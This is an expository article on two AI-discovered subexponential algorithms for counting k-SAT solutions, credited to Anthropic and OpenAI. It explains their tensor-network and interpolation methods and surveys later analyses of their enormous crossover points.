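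The smallest example with a gain has four nodes in a square, with a and a′ in the top row and b and b′ below them. The diagonals cause the difficulty because merging each row into a single node leaves both diagonals running between the two merged nodes, as does merging each column.

Suppose for now that each diagonal carries one bit. Node a holds x and b′ holds its copy v; node a′ holds y and b holds its copy u. The contraction contains the factor [x = v][y = u], where a bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. If the rows are merged, the top node has to pass both x and y to the bottom node. If the columns are merged, two bits still have to cross between the merged nodes.

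This identity replaces the factor by two terms:

2[x = v][y = u] = [x ⊕ y = u ⊕ v] · ((−1)^{xy + uv} + (−1)^{xu + yv})

Here ⊕ is addition of bits without carrying, so 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. If x ⊕ y differs from u ⊕ v, both sides are 0. These are the remaining eight cases:

| x y u v | [x = v][y = u] | (−1)^{xy + uv} | (−1)^{xu + yv} | Sum of the signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| 0 0 1 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
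| 0 1 0 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| 1 0 0 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| 1 0 1 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | 2 |

In the term with (−1)^{xy + uv}, the factor (−1)^{xy} depends only on the top row and (−1)^{uv} only on the bottom row. Only the single bit x ⊕ y has to pass between the rows, but two bits still have to pass between the columns. The term with (−1)^{xu + yv} needs one bit between the columns and two between the rows, because x and u are in the left column and y and v are in the right. The original factor needed two bits in both directions. The algorithm merges rows for one term and columns for the other.

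The identity is a form of an old fact about complex numbers. The length of a product is the product of the lengths, so

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

The mixed products cancel when the right-hand side is expanded, which gives the zeros in the last column of the table. The signs follow the multiplication table of 1 and i, so a minus sign appears only for i · i.

Anthropic uses the corresponding identity for sums of eight squares, which comes from the octonions, a number system with eight basic units. Label the units e_p by three-bit strings p. The product of two units is again a unit up to sign, e_p e_q = σ(p, q) e_{p ⊕ q}, with σ(p, q) equal to +1 or −1. For three-bit strings x, y, u and v,

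2[x = v][y = u] = [x ⊕ y = u ⊕ v] · (σ(x, y) σ(v, u) + σ(x, u) σ(v, y)).

Three bits cross in the good direction and six in the bad one, nine in all instead of twelve.

This is the same ratio as for complex numbers, and the octonions' advantage appears only with longer strings. The algorithm cuts a string of λ bits into t blocks and applies the identity to each block in either its row form or its column form, which gives 2^t terms for a single pair of diagonals. Anthropic groups the terms by their number of column-form blocks, which leaves only t + 1 pieces. Extra bits then have to cross to record which form each block took, about t in each direction in the worst case.

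The plain equality tests use 4λ bits in total over both directions. With one-bit blocks, t = λ, and a piece can use more, 3λ + 2λ = 5λ bits. Two-bit blocks, which use the four-dimensional quaternions, need 3λ + λ = 4λ, the same as the plain tests. Three-bit blocks reduce the total to 3λ + 2λ/3, or about 3.67λ. The series ends there, since Adolf Hurwitz proved in 1898 that such identities exist only for one, two, four and eight squares.

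Majdoddin calculated how much the new step saves on four nodes. Every fixed order of merging and every method based on rank needs at least N⁴ steps, where N = 2^λ. If r × r matrices could be multiplied in about r² steps, which remains hypothetical, the octonion identity would give about N^{1/3} terms taking at most about N^{7/2} steps each, for a total of N^{23/6}. With the matrix multiplication bounds known in October 2026, a refined version takes about N^{3.93} steps. Three nodes have no two disjoint edges to rewrite, and Majdoddin proved that signed network sums do not improve on matrix multiplication in that case.

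### A better set of pieces

For its final bound Anthropic replaces the octonion blocks with pieces that treat the whole string at once. They come from integer partitions. A partition of h is a way of writing h as a sum of positive integers, ignoring the order; the number 4 has five. Let p(h) be the number of partitions of h, and take the smallest h of at least 2 for which p(h) is at least 2^λ, so that every λ-bit string can have a partition as its label. Anthropic constructs pieces A_s, with s running from −2h to 2h, such that

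A_{−2h} + … + A_{2h} = h! · [x = v][y = u].

To leading order, piece A_s needs log₂ p(2h + s) bits between the rows and log₂ p(2h − s) between the columns. The logarithm of p(E) grows in proportion to √E, and log₂ p(h) is about λ. The two costs are therefore close to

λ√(2 + s/h) and λ√(2 − s/h).

At one extreme, s = 2h, the piece contributes 2λ between the rows and almost nothing between the columns. The total is largest in the middle, at s = 0, where it is 2√2 λ. This is 1/√2, or about 0.707, of the 4λ for the plain equality tests. By the count above, the octonion blocks gave a factor of 11/12 at best.

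### The recursion

The full algorithm places K = g² nodes on a g × g grid. Any two rows and two columns form a rectangle, whose diagonals are a pair of edges like those in the four-node example. Every edge between nodes in different rows and different columns is a diagonal of exactly one rectangle. When g is large, these diagonals include nearly all the edges.

The algorithm replaces the equality tests on each pair of diagonals with the sum of pieces and multiplies everything out. Each choice of one piece per rectangle gives a network. For each network, the algorithm either merges every row into a single node or merges every column, whichever leaves fewer edge bits. A piece contributes at most about 2√2 λ bits over both directions together, so in at least one direction the average per rectangle is at most about √2 λ, down from 2λ. The merged network has g nodes and about 1/√2 times as many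 edge bits as before, and the algorithm solves it by the same method.

This works only because each pair of diagonals has few pieces. The grid has about g⁴/4 rectangles, and the number of networks is the number of pieces raised to that power. Before Anthropic groups the terms, the octonion expansion has 2^{λ/3} of them per rectangle. With that many pieces, the number of networks alone would add 1/6 to the exponent per edge bit at every level, and e could never approach zero. The partition has 4h + 1 pieces, which grows only as λ², so for long strings the number of networks adds little to the exponent.

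Different pairs of merged nodes may share very different numbers of bits, but a clique sum needs the same number on every edge. The algorithm therefore combines the g merged nodes into a smaller number of equal groups. With positive probability, a random grouping makes every two groups share close to the average number of bits, so a suitable grouping exists. Trying all the groupings takes little time compared with the rest of the algorithm.

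With K_ℓ nodes and exponent e_ℓ at level ℓ, the recursion is

K_{ℓ+1} = (s_ℓ K_ℓ)²,  e_{ℓ+1} = (1/√2 + 3ζ_ℓ) e_ℓ + 6/K_ℓ.

Here s_ℓ is the number of merged nodes in a group, ζ_ℓ is an allowance for groups that are not quite balanced, and 6/K_ℓ covers the bits inside the groups. Anthropic starts with 2^18 nodes and exhaustive search, and sets s_ℓ = 2^{3ℓ+18} and ζ_ℓ = 2^{−ℓ−5}. The recursion then gives these values:

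| Level | Nodes | Exponent per edge bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^18 | 1 |
| 1 | 2^72 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2^186 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2^420 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 2^894 | 0.32 |

It takes three levels, and 2^420 nodes, for the exponent to drop just below 4/9, the limit for merging in a fixed order.

Apart from the effect of group sizes, each level squares K, which doubles log K, and divides e by √2. After ℓ levels, log K has grown by a factor of about 2^ℓ and e has shrunk by the square root of that, 2^{ℓ/2}, so e is proportional to 1/√(log K). The allowance for unbalanced groups does not change this, because it halves at each level and raises e by less than 30 per cent over the whole recursion.

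Any constant factor below 1 would also have made e tend to zero. With a factor of ρ per level, e falls as (log K)^(−log₂(1/ρ)). The octonion blocks have ρ = 11/12, which gives an exponent of about −0.126. With them, e would have fallen much more slowly, but still fast enough to refute ETH.

The algorithm still has to choose K. A larger K gives a smaller exponent, but parts of the running time grow with K regardless of e. To keep these small, Anthropic first splits the clauses into 3K⁸ clusters and takes K no larger than m^{1/9}. Then log K is a constant fraction of log m, so e is O(1/√log m). There are at most km edge bits, and the running time comes to

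2^{O(km/√log m)}.

For 3-SAT with as many clauses as variables, this bound beats exhaustive search only when log₂ m exceeds 8,000, because the square root of a logarithm grows very slowly.

### From clauses to variables

To get a bound in n, Anthropic first applies the sparsification lemma, which yields at most 2^{εn} formulas. Let Δ, which depends on ε, be the largest number of clauses that contain the same variable in any one of these formulas. The algorithm counts solutions, so the split must not count an assignment twice. Brunner and colleagues give a version of the lemma in which no assignment satisfies two of the formulas, so their counts can be added. For example, the sunflower step from the first section can require the heart to be false in the copy that receives the petals.

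Running the clause-based algorithm on each sparse formula is already enough to refute ETH. The 3-SAT bound from the first section allows up to (3/ε)^9 clauses per variable, so the exponent of the total running time is εn plus a term of order n/(ε^9 √log n). The two terms balance when ε is about (log n)^{−1/20}, which gives 2^{O(n/(log n)^{1/20})} time. This is subexponential, but the extra clauses cancel most of the clause-based algorithm's saving.

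To keep more of it, Anthropic builds a second network whose nodes hold variables instead of clauses, and handles the clauses by inclusion–exclusion. For any assignment, each even-sized subset of the clauses it violates contributes 1, and each odd-sized subset contributes −1. These contributions sum to 1 if the assignment violates no clauses and 0 otherwise, so only satisfying assignments count.

Large subsets would take too long to process, so the algorithm stops at subsets of about n/log Δ clauses. The truncated sum can then be wrong for assignments that violate more clauses than that, so the algorithm removes those assignments with parity checks. Each check is a set of clauses, and it removes every assignment that violates an odd number of them. Satisfying assignments violate none, so they always pass. Anthropic uses an explicit family of checks. For any assignment with many violations,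 at least a quarter of the checks in the family remove it. Some check therefore removes at least a quarter of the remaining assignments with many violations. Since there are at most 2^n of these at the start, O(n) checks chosen this way remove them all.

The edges of this network carry O(kn log Δ) bits in total, whereas the clause network for the same formula could need about nΔ. The constant is large. Majdoddin puts the total at about 2,500 bits per variable, counting each shared bit at both ends, compared with 4 for the clause network of a 3-SAT formula with m = n.

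The exponent of the running time is now εn plus O(kn log Δ/√log n). Setting ε to about 1/√log n makes the first part small enough. Δ is a power of 1/ε, with an exponent proportional to k, so log Δ is O(k log log n). The result is

2^{O(k²n log log n/√log n)}.

The extra log log n factor is thus the logarithm of the formula's density after sparsification. The factor disappears if the formula's size is measured by its length L, the total number of literals, because sparsification is then unnecessary. Brunner and colleagues credit Li with observing that the new algorithms solve SAT in 2^{O(L/√log L)} time, even with clauses of unlimited length. For fixed k, OpenAI's algorithm has the same bound in n, including the log log n factor, but achieves it by a different method.

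## How OpenAI's algorithm works and how it differs

OpenAI's paper, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, proves that for every fixed k a deterministic algorithm can count the satisfying assignments of a k-SAT formula in polynomial space and in time

2^{O(n log log n/√log n)},

up to a factor polynomial in n + m. If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, the log log n factor disappears. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the construction and trace its constants. They worked within days of the paper's appearance, with a good deal of help from Claude Opus 5.5, and took its proofs as given.

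The paper contains two algorithms, which Szeider analyses separately in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The main text gives an interpolation algorithm whose exponent, O(n(log log n)²/√log n), is slightly larger than the theorem's. OpenAI's Lean proof covers this weaker bound, according to Popular AI. The algorithm in Appendix D contracts tensor networks and attains the theorem's bound.

### Interpolating the count

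The main-text algorithm exploits a case in which counting solutions is easy. Suppose the variables of a 100-variable formula fall into two sets of 50, and no clause mentions variables from both. One can then count the solutions for each set separately and multiply the two counts, trying 2 × 2^50 assignments instead of 2^100. Hard formulas rarely split this way. In a random formula, a large share of the clauses connect the two sets, however one divides the variables.

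OpenAI's algorithm therefore deforms the formula until it does split, then uses the deformed versions to recover the number of solutions to the original. It first writes this number as a sum of products. Each clause becomes a polynomial that equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false; for example, x ∨ y becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Multiplying these polynomials and summing over all assignments gives the number of solutions.

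The algorithm then introduces a parameter T and replaces each variable in a clause with a weighted combination of variables. The weights are polynomials in T, so the whole sum is also a polynomial, H(T). At T = 0 each combination is the original variable, so H(0) is the count. At other values of T the combinations need not be 0 or 1, so H(T) doesn't count anything, but it still gives a point on the polynomial's curve.

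Dias and Lima give a small example, (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z). It has five solutions: four with y true, and one with y false and the other two variables true. The clauses share y, so the formula does not split. Replace y in the second clause by (1 − T)y + Tz. Summing over the eight assignments gives

H(T) = 5 − 2T.

At T = 1 the second clause becomes z ∨ z, and the formula splits into two parts. The part on {x, y} has three solutions and the part on {z} has one, so H(1) = 3 × 1 = 3. H is a straight line, so its value and slope at T = 1 determine H(0).

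The slope is a little harder to compute, because a slight change in T reconnects the clauses. At T = 1, the derivative of the second clause's polynomial is −y(1 − z), which is nonzero only when y = 1 and z = 0. Both values of x then satisfy the first clause, so the slope is −2. Moving back from T = 1 to T = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5, the correct count.

Larger formulas also need higher derivatives. The algorithm computes derivatives up to order q by inclusion–exclusion over sets of at most q variables, and the number of such sets grows quickly with q.

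### Preparing and dividing the formula

The amount of information needed to recover H(0) depends on the degree of H, so the algorithm first limits how often each variable occurs. It sparsifies the formula in a way that preserves the count and splits long clauses. It then replaces a variable that still occurs in many clauses by copies x₁, …, x_s, and adds the clauses

(¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ … ∧ (¬x_s ∨ x₁).

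These force all the copies to take the same value, so the number of solutions stays the same. Each copy occurs once in an original clause and twice in this cycle, so the formula has at most 3n occurrences, where n is now the number of variables after this step. If the weights have degree at most R in T, then H has degree at most 3nR.

No single value of T disconnects all the clauses of a hard formula. At each value of T it uses, the algorithm divides the variables into r groups and assigns each clause to a group. The clause may depend on variables outside its group only through a few sums, which Dias and Lima call summaries. For example, the blend x₁ + T(x₂ + x₃) is x₁ at T = 0, but at T = 1 it is the number of true variables among the three. That number has four possible values, while the variables have eight possible settings. With ten variables, the number of true variables has 11 possible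 values, and there are 1,024 possible settings.

Once the algorithm fixes a value for every summary, the groups are independent. It counts the solutions for each group by exhaustive search, multiplies the counts, and sums these products over all combinations of summary values.

### Where the saving comes from

At each value of T, the running time is roughly the product of three numbers:

| Work | Approximate number of cases |
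|---|---|
| Sets of variables for the derivatives | Σ_{j ≤ q} 2^j (n choose j) |
| Combinations of summary values | (2D + 1)^{2εn} |
| Assignments to one group | 2^{2n/r} |

There are at most 2εn summaries, and each takes at most 2D + 1 values. Smaller groups require more summaries, while using fewer summaries or fewer values of T requires more derivatives. Dias and Lima say the paper's central technical step is a construction that keeps all three numbers small at once.

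The construction uses about log n/log log n values of T, weights of degree about √log n, and r ≈ √log n/(log log n)² groups. The largest derivative order q is therefore about 3n log log n/√log n. This is a shrinking fraction of n, but the number of ways to choose q variables adds another log log n factor to the exponent. Each group has 2n/r variables, which gives an exponent of the same order. The summaries contribute an exponent of at most this order, because there are about n/(r log n) of them and the logarithm of D is at most about (log n)/128. All three exponents are O(n(log log n)²/√log n). The algorithm is faster than exhaustive search because it never searches more than one group at a time, and each group is a shrinking fraction of the formula.

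The algorithm uses polynomial space because it can process the cases one at a time and keep only running totals. Recovering H(0) takes about 3nR values and derivatives, each with polynomially many digits.

For dense formulas, preparation uses up most of the saving, and this version of the algorithm solves general 3-SAT with an exponent of O(n(log log n)⁴/(log n)^{1/6}). OpenAI uses error-correcting codes to replace clauses with parity checks on short lists of clauses. This lowers the exponent to O(n(log log n)²/√log n) for k-SAT with any fixed k, regardless of the number of clauses.

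### What limits the clause-based version

Dias and Lima also proved a limit on the version without parity checks. A blend can drop its original variable at a given value of T only if that variable's weight is zero there. In the small example the weight is 1 − T, so the blend can drop the variable only at T = 1.

The product of the original variables' weights over all occurrences is a polynomial G of degree at most 3nR, with G(0) = 1. Suppose that more than q of the weights were zero at every value of T that the algorithm uses. Then G and its first q derivatives would be zero at all those values, and the interpolation would return G(0) = 0 instead of 1. So at least one of the values makes at most q occurrences drop their variable, and a densely connected formula cannot split easily there.

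For random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable, this gives a running time of at least 2^{c√n} for some constant c > 0. Even a chain such as (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ … takes at least 2^{cn^{1/3}} time, although a simple method counts its solutions in linear time. These lower bounds assume that each step takes as much time as it does in OpenAI's version. They are far below the proved running time, so a much faster version of the same scheme remains possible. They do not apply to the parity version or to Appendix D.

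### The tensor-network algorithm in Appendix D

For formulas with n variables and up to about n log log n clauses, Appendix D uses a network with one node per clause. A tree of equality tests connects the occurrences of each variable, and an extra node divides every edge in two. If every variable in a 3-SAT formula with m clauses occurs at least three times, the network has 12m − 6n edges, each carrying one bit. At 4.26 clauses per variable, that is about 45 bits per variable, compared with 11.78 in Anthropic's clause network. Denser formulas go through parity checks first.

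The algorithm again recovers a value at zero from values elsewhere, but it calculates modulo a power of two. This loses no information, because the count is at most 2^n and so its remainder modulo 2^{n+1} determines it. It also makes individual values more informative, because F(T) − F(0) is a multiple of T for any polynomial F with integer coefficients. The value at T = 4 alone gives the count's remainder modulo 4, whatever the polynomial's degree. In the small example, H(4) = −3 and the true count is 5, a difference of 8. OpenAI's rule chooses how many derivatives to use at each T according to how many times 2 divides T.

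Appendix D also replaces the inclusion–exclusion over sets of variables. It introduces auxiliary "mode" variables with weights 1, 2, 3 and so on, and lists the combinations whose total weight stays within a budget p. With N mode variables of each weight, the number of combinations is roughly

e^{2π√(pN/6)}.

For N = 1, this is the leading growth of the number of integer partitions of p, the same function Anthropic uses to build its pieces. Dias and Lima counted the combinations exactly in three small cases, and the logarithms of their counts were 10 to 13 per cent below this estimate.

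The √log n in the theorem also comes from the formula. In a network with M edges, N is 6M/D and p is at least 24MD/u, where D now depends on T and u is proportional to log(n + m). Multiplying N and p cancels D, which leaves an exponent proportional to M/√log(n + m).

Each combination leaves smaller networks to contract, with at most 3/32 of the edges. The recursion stops once a network has about (n + m)/√log(n + m) edges, few enough for the algorithm to sum over all their values directly. Because the networks shrink quickly, the top level accounts for most of the exponent. Dias and Lima estimate that the deeper levels together add about 15 per cent.

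In a network of size s, a node may have up to about s^{9/10} edges, so its full table could have 2^{s^{9/10}} entries, too many to store in polynomial space. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) gives a slightly more general form of the contraction theorem, which requires only that a polynomial-space procedure can compute any given entry. The algorithm can then compute entries as it needs them instead of storing the whole table.

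### One method or two

The two companies' algorithms have the same bounds up to constants, but their theorems promise different things:

| | OpenAI, main text | OpenAI, Appendix D | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central idea | Interpolate from deformed formulas that split | Contract a network by interpolation modulo a power of two | Rewrite equality tests as a signed sum, then merge rows or columns |
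| Exponent for k-SAT, k fixed | O(n(log log n)²/√log n) | O(n log log n/√log n) | O(n log log n/√log n) |
| Exponent with O(n) clauses | O(n(log log n)²/√log n) | O(n/√log n) | O(n/√log n) |
| Space | Polynomial | Polynomial | No bound in the theorem |

Wu and Wang restate Anthropic's theorem with only a time bound. Anthropic's algorithm uses large tables, each with about 2^{2S/K} entries when K nodes share S bits. However, Anthropic's theorem is more explicit about how its bound depends on the clause length k. One constant covers every k, and the bound in n grows as k², whereas the constant in OpenAI's bound depends on k in an unspecified way.

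In *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, Carmen Strassle and Bernardo Subercaseaux treat OpenAI's contraction theorem and the corresponding results in Anthropic's paper as analogues. They use either one to solve constraint problems in which each constraint is a circuit on up to n^{9/10} variables. Both companies' algorithms combine sparsification with parity checks to handle dense formulas.

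The two algorithms contract the networks differently. Ruhollah Majdoddin's *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* defines a class of "rewrite-and-merge" algorithms that includes Anthropic's recursion but not OpenAI's Appendix D. Anthropic's algorithm also saves time by a similar factor at every level of its recursion, whereas OpenAI's obtains the √log n saving at the top level and uses recursion to finish the smaller networks.

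The two algorithms are therefore better described as separate methods than as two forms of one method. They share mainly the translation from formulas to networks and the treatment of dense formulas. Both also use the growth of integer partitions, but for different purposes. Anthropic labels bit strings with partitions, while OpenAI's bound comes from counting combinations of mode variables.

### Earlier work behind the algorithms

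Both algorithms depend on the sparsification lemma of Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane, and on later work that made it quantitative and adapted it to counting. OpenAI's use of copies tied together in a cycle comes from Craig Tovey's 1984 paper on restricted forms of satisfiability. Hermite interpolation, which recovers a polynomial from its values and derivatives, is a standard technique.

Interpolation also has a long history in the theory of counting. Dias and Lima trace counting through polynomial identities to Leslie Valiant's 1979 work on the permanent, a sum of products of matrix entries. They also mention Radu Curticapean's block interpolation, which researchers had used to prove tight lower bounds for counting problems. OpenAI's model instead used interpolation to count faster than those bounds had seemed to allow.

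Anthropic's 92 references include a study of tensor network complexity by Per Austrin, Petteri Kaski and Kaie Kubjas, and one of tensor rank by Matthias Christandl, Péter Vrana and Jeroen Zuiddam. These two cover the older approaches from the previous section, which are merging tables in a fixed order and writing the sum as rank-one products. The references also include Helena Albuquerque and Shahn Majid's 1999 paper on the octonions. The bibliography doesn't show which of these works the model used to find the algorithm.

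### Later improvements and extensions

Strassle and Subercaseaux extended the saving to a broader class of computations. Subercaseaux's first simulation of nondeterministic machines, from October, had a factor of (log log T)³ in its exponent. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, dated 10 November, removes it and simulates t steps in time

2^{O(t/√log t)}.

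The usual translation of t steps into a 3-SAT formula produces about t log t variables, and the extra factor of log t would more than cancel the saving. Strassle and Subercaseaux divide the computation into periods of b steps and try all 2^{O(t/b)} patterns in which the machine's heads can move between blocks of tape. For each pattern, they write one circuit constraint per period. The resulting problem has only O(t) variables, and the network algorithms can solve it directly. This proves Richard Lipton's conjecture that a simulation in time 2^{εt} exists for every ε > 0.

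Fast counting also leads to lower bounds on circuits. If small circuits could describe the solutions of certain formulas, a nondeterministic machine could guess such a circuit and check it with the counting algorithm in less time than a known theorem on nondeterministic time allows. OpenAI's paper uses this argument to show that some problem in the class E^NP needs at least on the order of m√log m two-input gates for infinitely many input lengths m. E^NP contains the problems solvable in 2^{O(m)} time with access to a subroutine for NP problems. Wu and Wang used Anthropic's theorem to extend the result to circuits whose AND and OR gates have any number of inputs, losing a log log m factor. They also adapted OpenAI's contraction theorem to circuits with a limited number of large symmetric gates, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are true, and kept the full m√log m bound.

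Majdoddin's changes to Anthropic's recursion lower its constants but leave the form of its bound unchanged. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* also proves that any algorithm that merges the rows or columns of a grid, as Anthropic's does, has an exponent of at least 1/log₂ K per edge bit. Anthropic's exponent is proportional to 1/√log K, so there is room for improvement. If a grid algorithm reached the lower limit of 1/log₂ K, the same reduction would count the solutions of sparse formulas in about 2^{O(m/log m)} time. For algorithms with two balanced merges of a uniform kind, Majdoddin proved a limit of 1/(log₂ K)³, so they cannot run in 2^{n^{1−c}} time for any constant c > 0.

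## At what input size the algorithms would help

Neither algorithm would solve any formula that a computer could store faster than existing algorithms do. A subexponential algorithm is faster than an exponential one only above some input size, called the crossover point. Researchers who worked through the constants in the two papers found crossover points with 126 digits or more.

### How slowly the exponent falls

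Both companies' general bounds have the form 2^{Cn log log n/√log n}, where C is a constant. The table shows the exponent divided by n, assuming C = 1 and base-2 logarithms. For comparison, exhaustive search has a value of 1, and the best randomized 3-SAT algorithm in the 2019 list of records has a value of 0.386.

| Variables | O(n) clauses: 1/√log n | Any number of clauses: log log n/√log n | OpenAI's main text: (log log n)²/√log n |
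|---|---|---|---|
| 2^16 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| 2^64 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| 2^1024 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| 2^65536 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 1 |

For a formula with as many variables as the observable universe has atoms (roughly 10^80, or 2^266), the general bound would only halve the exponent of exhaustive search. The bound would fall below that of the 0.386 algorithm at about 2^560 variables.

All of this assumes C = 1, and the crossover point is very sensitive to C. Dias and Lima calculated the effect for OpenAI's bounds, using natural logarithms as OpenAI's paper does. With O(n) clauses, the bound Cn/√ln n falls below n when ln n exceeds C², so the crossover point is e^{C²}, and doubling C raises it to the fourth power. It is about 10^43 for C = 10 and 10^1086 for C = 50. The general bound is even more sensitive. Its crossover point is about 10^32 if C is 2, but raising C to 3 moves it to 10^126,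 and a C of 10 moves it to 10^3517.

### The constants in OpenAI's algorithm

OpenAI's paper doesn't state its constants, but they can be derived from its parameter choices. Szeider calculated how large an input must be before the algorithms do anything other than exhaustive search. For the main-text algorithm, the input must have at least about 2^(10^10) variables. The Appendix D algorithm is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

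The second number comes from a rounding step. Appendix D sets one of its parameters to log₂(n + m)/2^17, rounded down. The recursion can start only if this parameter is at least 1, so log₂(n + m) must be at least roughly 2^17 = 131,072.

Above that size the recursion runs, but its proved bound is at first far worse than that of exhaustive search. Dias and Lima found that the top level alone adds at least 16,077/√log₂(n + m) to the exponent for each edge of the network. There are at least two edges per variable, so the bound can beat 2^n only if √log₂(n + m) exceeds about 32,000, which requires more than 2^(10^9) variables and clauses combined. Random 3-SAT formulas near the hardest density, 4.26 clauses per variable, have about 45 edges per variable, which raises the crossover point to at least 2^(5.3 × 10^11) variables, corresponding to C ≈ 600,000.

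Ruhollah Majdoddin's *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* also estimates the crossover points of Appendix D, but against the best known algorithms instead of exhaustive search. Measured in variables plus clauses, the crossover points are about 2^(4.4 × 10^10) for formulas with one clause per variable and 2^(1.4 × 10^12) at the hardest density. Improvements that Majdoddin considered justified but did not prove would reduce the first figure to about 2^370,000.

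### The levels of Anthropic's recursion

Anthropic's paper gives a crossover point of a little over 2^8000 clauses against exhaustive search when m = n. This follows from the recursion described earlier. By the paper's count, the network has fewer than 3m edge bits, so the exponent per edge bit has to fall below 1/3 to beat exhaustive search. It first does so at level 4, where the number of nodes, K, is 2^894. The algorithm can use K nodes only if the formula has at least K^9 clauses, which gives 2^8046.

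Exhaustive search is a weak baseline, however, so Majdoddin compared against the fastest published algorithms instead. For m = n, the fastest is a counting algorithm by Peng, Sheng and Xiao that takes about 1.4423^m, or 2^{0.528m}, steps. To beat it, the exponent per edge bit has to fall below 0.176, which requires six levels and 2^3762 nodes and raises the crossover point to 2^33858 clauses.

Majdoddin then lowered this number without altering the basic recursion. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

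| Change | log₂ of the crossover point in clauses, m = n | The same, m = 4.26n |
|---|---|---|
| Recursion as published | 33,858 | 552,042 |
| Use the smallest groups the proof allows | 28,761 | 246,356 |
| Start with fewer nodes | 22,264 | 197,966 |
| Contract the smallest networks with fast matrix multiplication | 5,396 | 51,204 |
| Count the edge bits exactly | 1,538 | 47,986 |
| Spread the equality tests evenly over the clusters of clauses | 417 | 10,766 |

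Fast matrix multiplication roughly halves the exponent at the start of the recursion, which saves two levels. Each level doubles the logarithm of K, so saving two divides the figure by about four. The last change lets the algorithm use K nodes on formulas with about K^2.4 clauses, instead of K^9, when m = n. All the figures are based on only the largest term of the running time, so the true crossover points are somewhat higher, but the other terms are tiny by comparison at these sizes.

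For 3-SAT with any number of clauses, the crossover point is much larger. The comparison is with Liu's deterministic algorithm, which takes 2^{0.4092n} steps. The parity checks for dense formulas add so many shared bits that, by the paper's inequalities, the recursion needs 31 levels, and the crossover point is 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. Counting the bits more carefully removes six levels and fast matrix multiplication removes two more, which lowers the crossover point to 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables. Majdoddin presents this last figure as an estimate, not a proved bound.

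For the variant that counts the assignments satisfying exactly j clauses, Majdoddin compared against the best algorithm for finding the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. When m = n, the crossover point fell from 2^68364 clauses to about 2^1016.

### Why the published figures differ

V. Tulsyan calculated crossover points independently in a note of 29 October, which Majdoddin cites. For Anthropic's algorithm, Tulsyan followed the counting argument in the company's Lean proof and compared the algorithm with exhaustive search. The results were 2^33858 clauses for m = n and 2^552040 for m = 4.26n. These are almost exactly Majdoddin's starting figures, although Majdoddin did not use exhaustive search for the comparison. A small difference in the running time to beat often doesn't matter, because the recursion advances in whole levels and the crossover point moves in jumps.

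Tulsyan then re-optimized the free parameters and obtained 2^7163 and 2^245009. Further changes that Tulsyan labelled heuristic lowered these to 2^1161 and 2^26621. Majdoddin later proved two of these changes and added others, which brought the final figures to 2^417 and 2^10766. Szeider, again comparing with exhaustive search, obtained 2^275616 clauses for Anthropic's algorithm on formulas with five clauses per variable.

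Analyses of OpenAI's Appendix D differ over an inequality in the proof that holds only when log₂(n + m) is at least 2^85. Tulsyan treated this condition as a requirement, which puts the crossover point beyond 2^(2^85). Majdoddin set the condition aside because the proof uses the inequality only to absorb some polynomial factors, and a much weaker condition would be enough for that. Dias and Lima noted the inequality but derived their lower bounds without it. Under all three readings, the crossover point is far above any usable size.

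### A limit on algorithms of this kind

Majdoddin's improvements removed most of the avoidable waste from the recursion, but the crossover points remained enormous. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* explains this with a lower bound for what it calls rewrite-and-merge algorithms. At each level, such an algorithm divides the edges of a network into small configurations, such as the two diagonals of a rectangle. It rewrites the equality tests on each configuration as an exact sum of pieces, then merges groups of nodes and solves the smaller networks that result. In every merge the algorithm uses, each configuration may touch at most two groups.

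The strongest result is the limit given in the previous section, 1/log₂ K per edge bit for grid algorithms such as Anthropic's. The proof starts with a single rectangle. Every exact way of rewriting it must include a piece that needs almost all the shared bits between the rows, because the original equality tests form a matrix of full rank, and a short sum of low-rank matrices cannot equal it. Some piece, possibly the same one, must also need almost all the shared bits between the columns.

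The algorithm has to evaluate every combination of pieces, including combinations that mix the two expensive kinds in whatever proportion makes merging rows as costly as merging columns. If e(K) is the exponent per edge bit on K nodes, this gives, for a grid with a rows and b columns,

1/e(ab) ≤ 1/e(a) + 1/e(b).

Logarithms add in the same way when numbers are multiplied, and by induction 1/e(K) is at most log₂ K.

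For general 3-SAT, the translation into a network produces about 1,270 edge bits per variable. To beat Liu's algorithm, the exponent per edge bit must be below 0.4092/1270, or about 0.00032. A grid algorithm therefore needs log₂ K to exceed about 3,100, and the translation needs at least K² variables. So no grid algorithm that uses this translation can beat Liu's algorithm on inputs with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, whatever pieces it uses.

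This limit depends on the estimate of 1,270 bits, and a translation with fewer bits would lower it. It is also much weaker outside grids. For the broader class with two balanced, uniform merges, Majdoddin's bound of 1/(log₂ K)³ rules out a gain only below about 2^29 (540 million) variables. A SAT instance of that size is large, but a computer can store it.

Anthropic's recursion also cannot help on any problem when the input has fewer than 2^56 clauses, however slow the competing algorithm is, because the first level can help only if its network has more than 2^28 nodes. At 24 bytes per clause, an input with 2^56 clauses would take up more than an exabyte.

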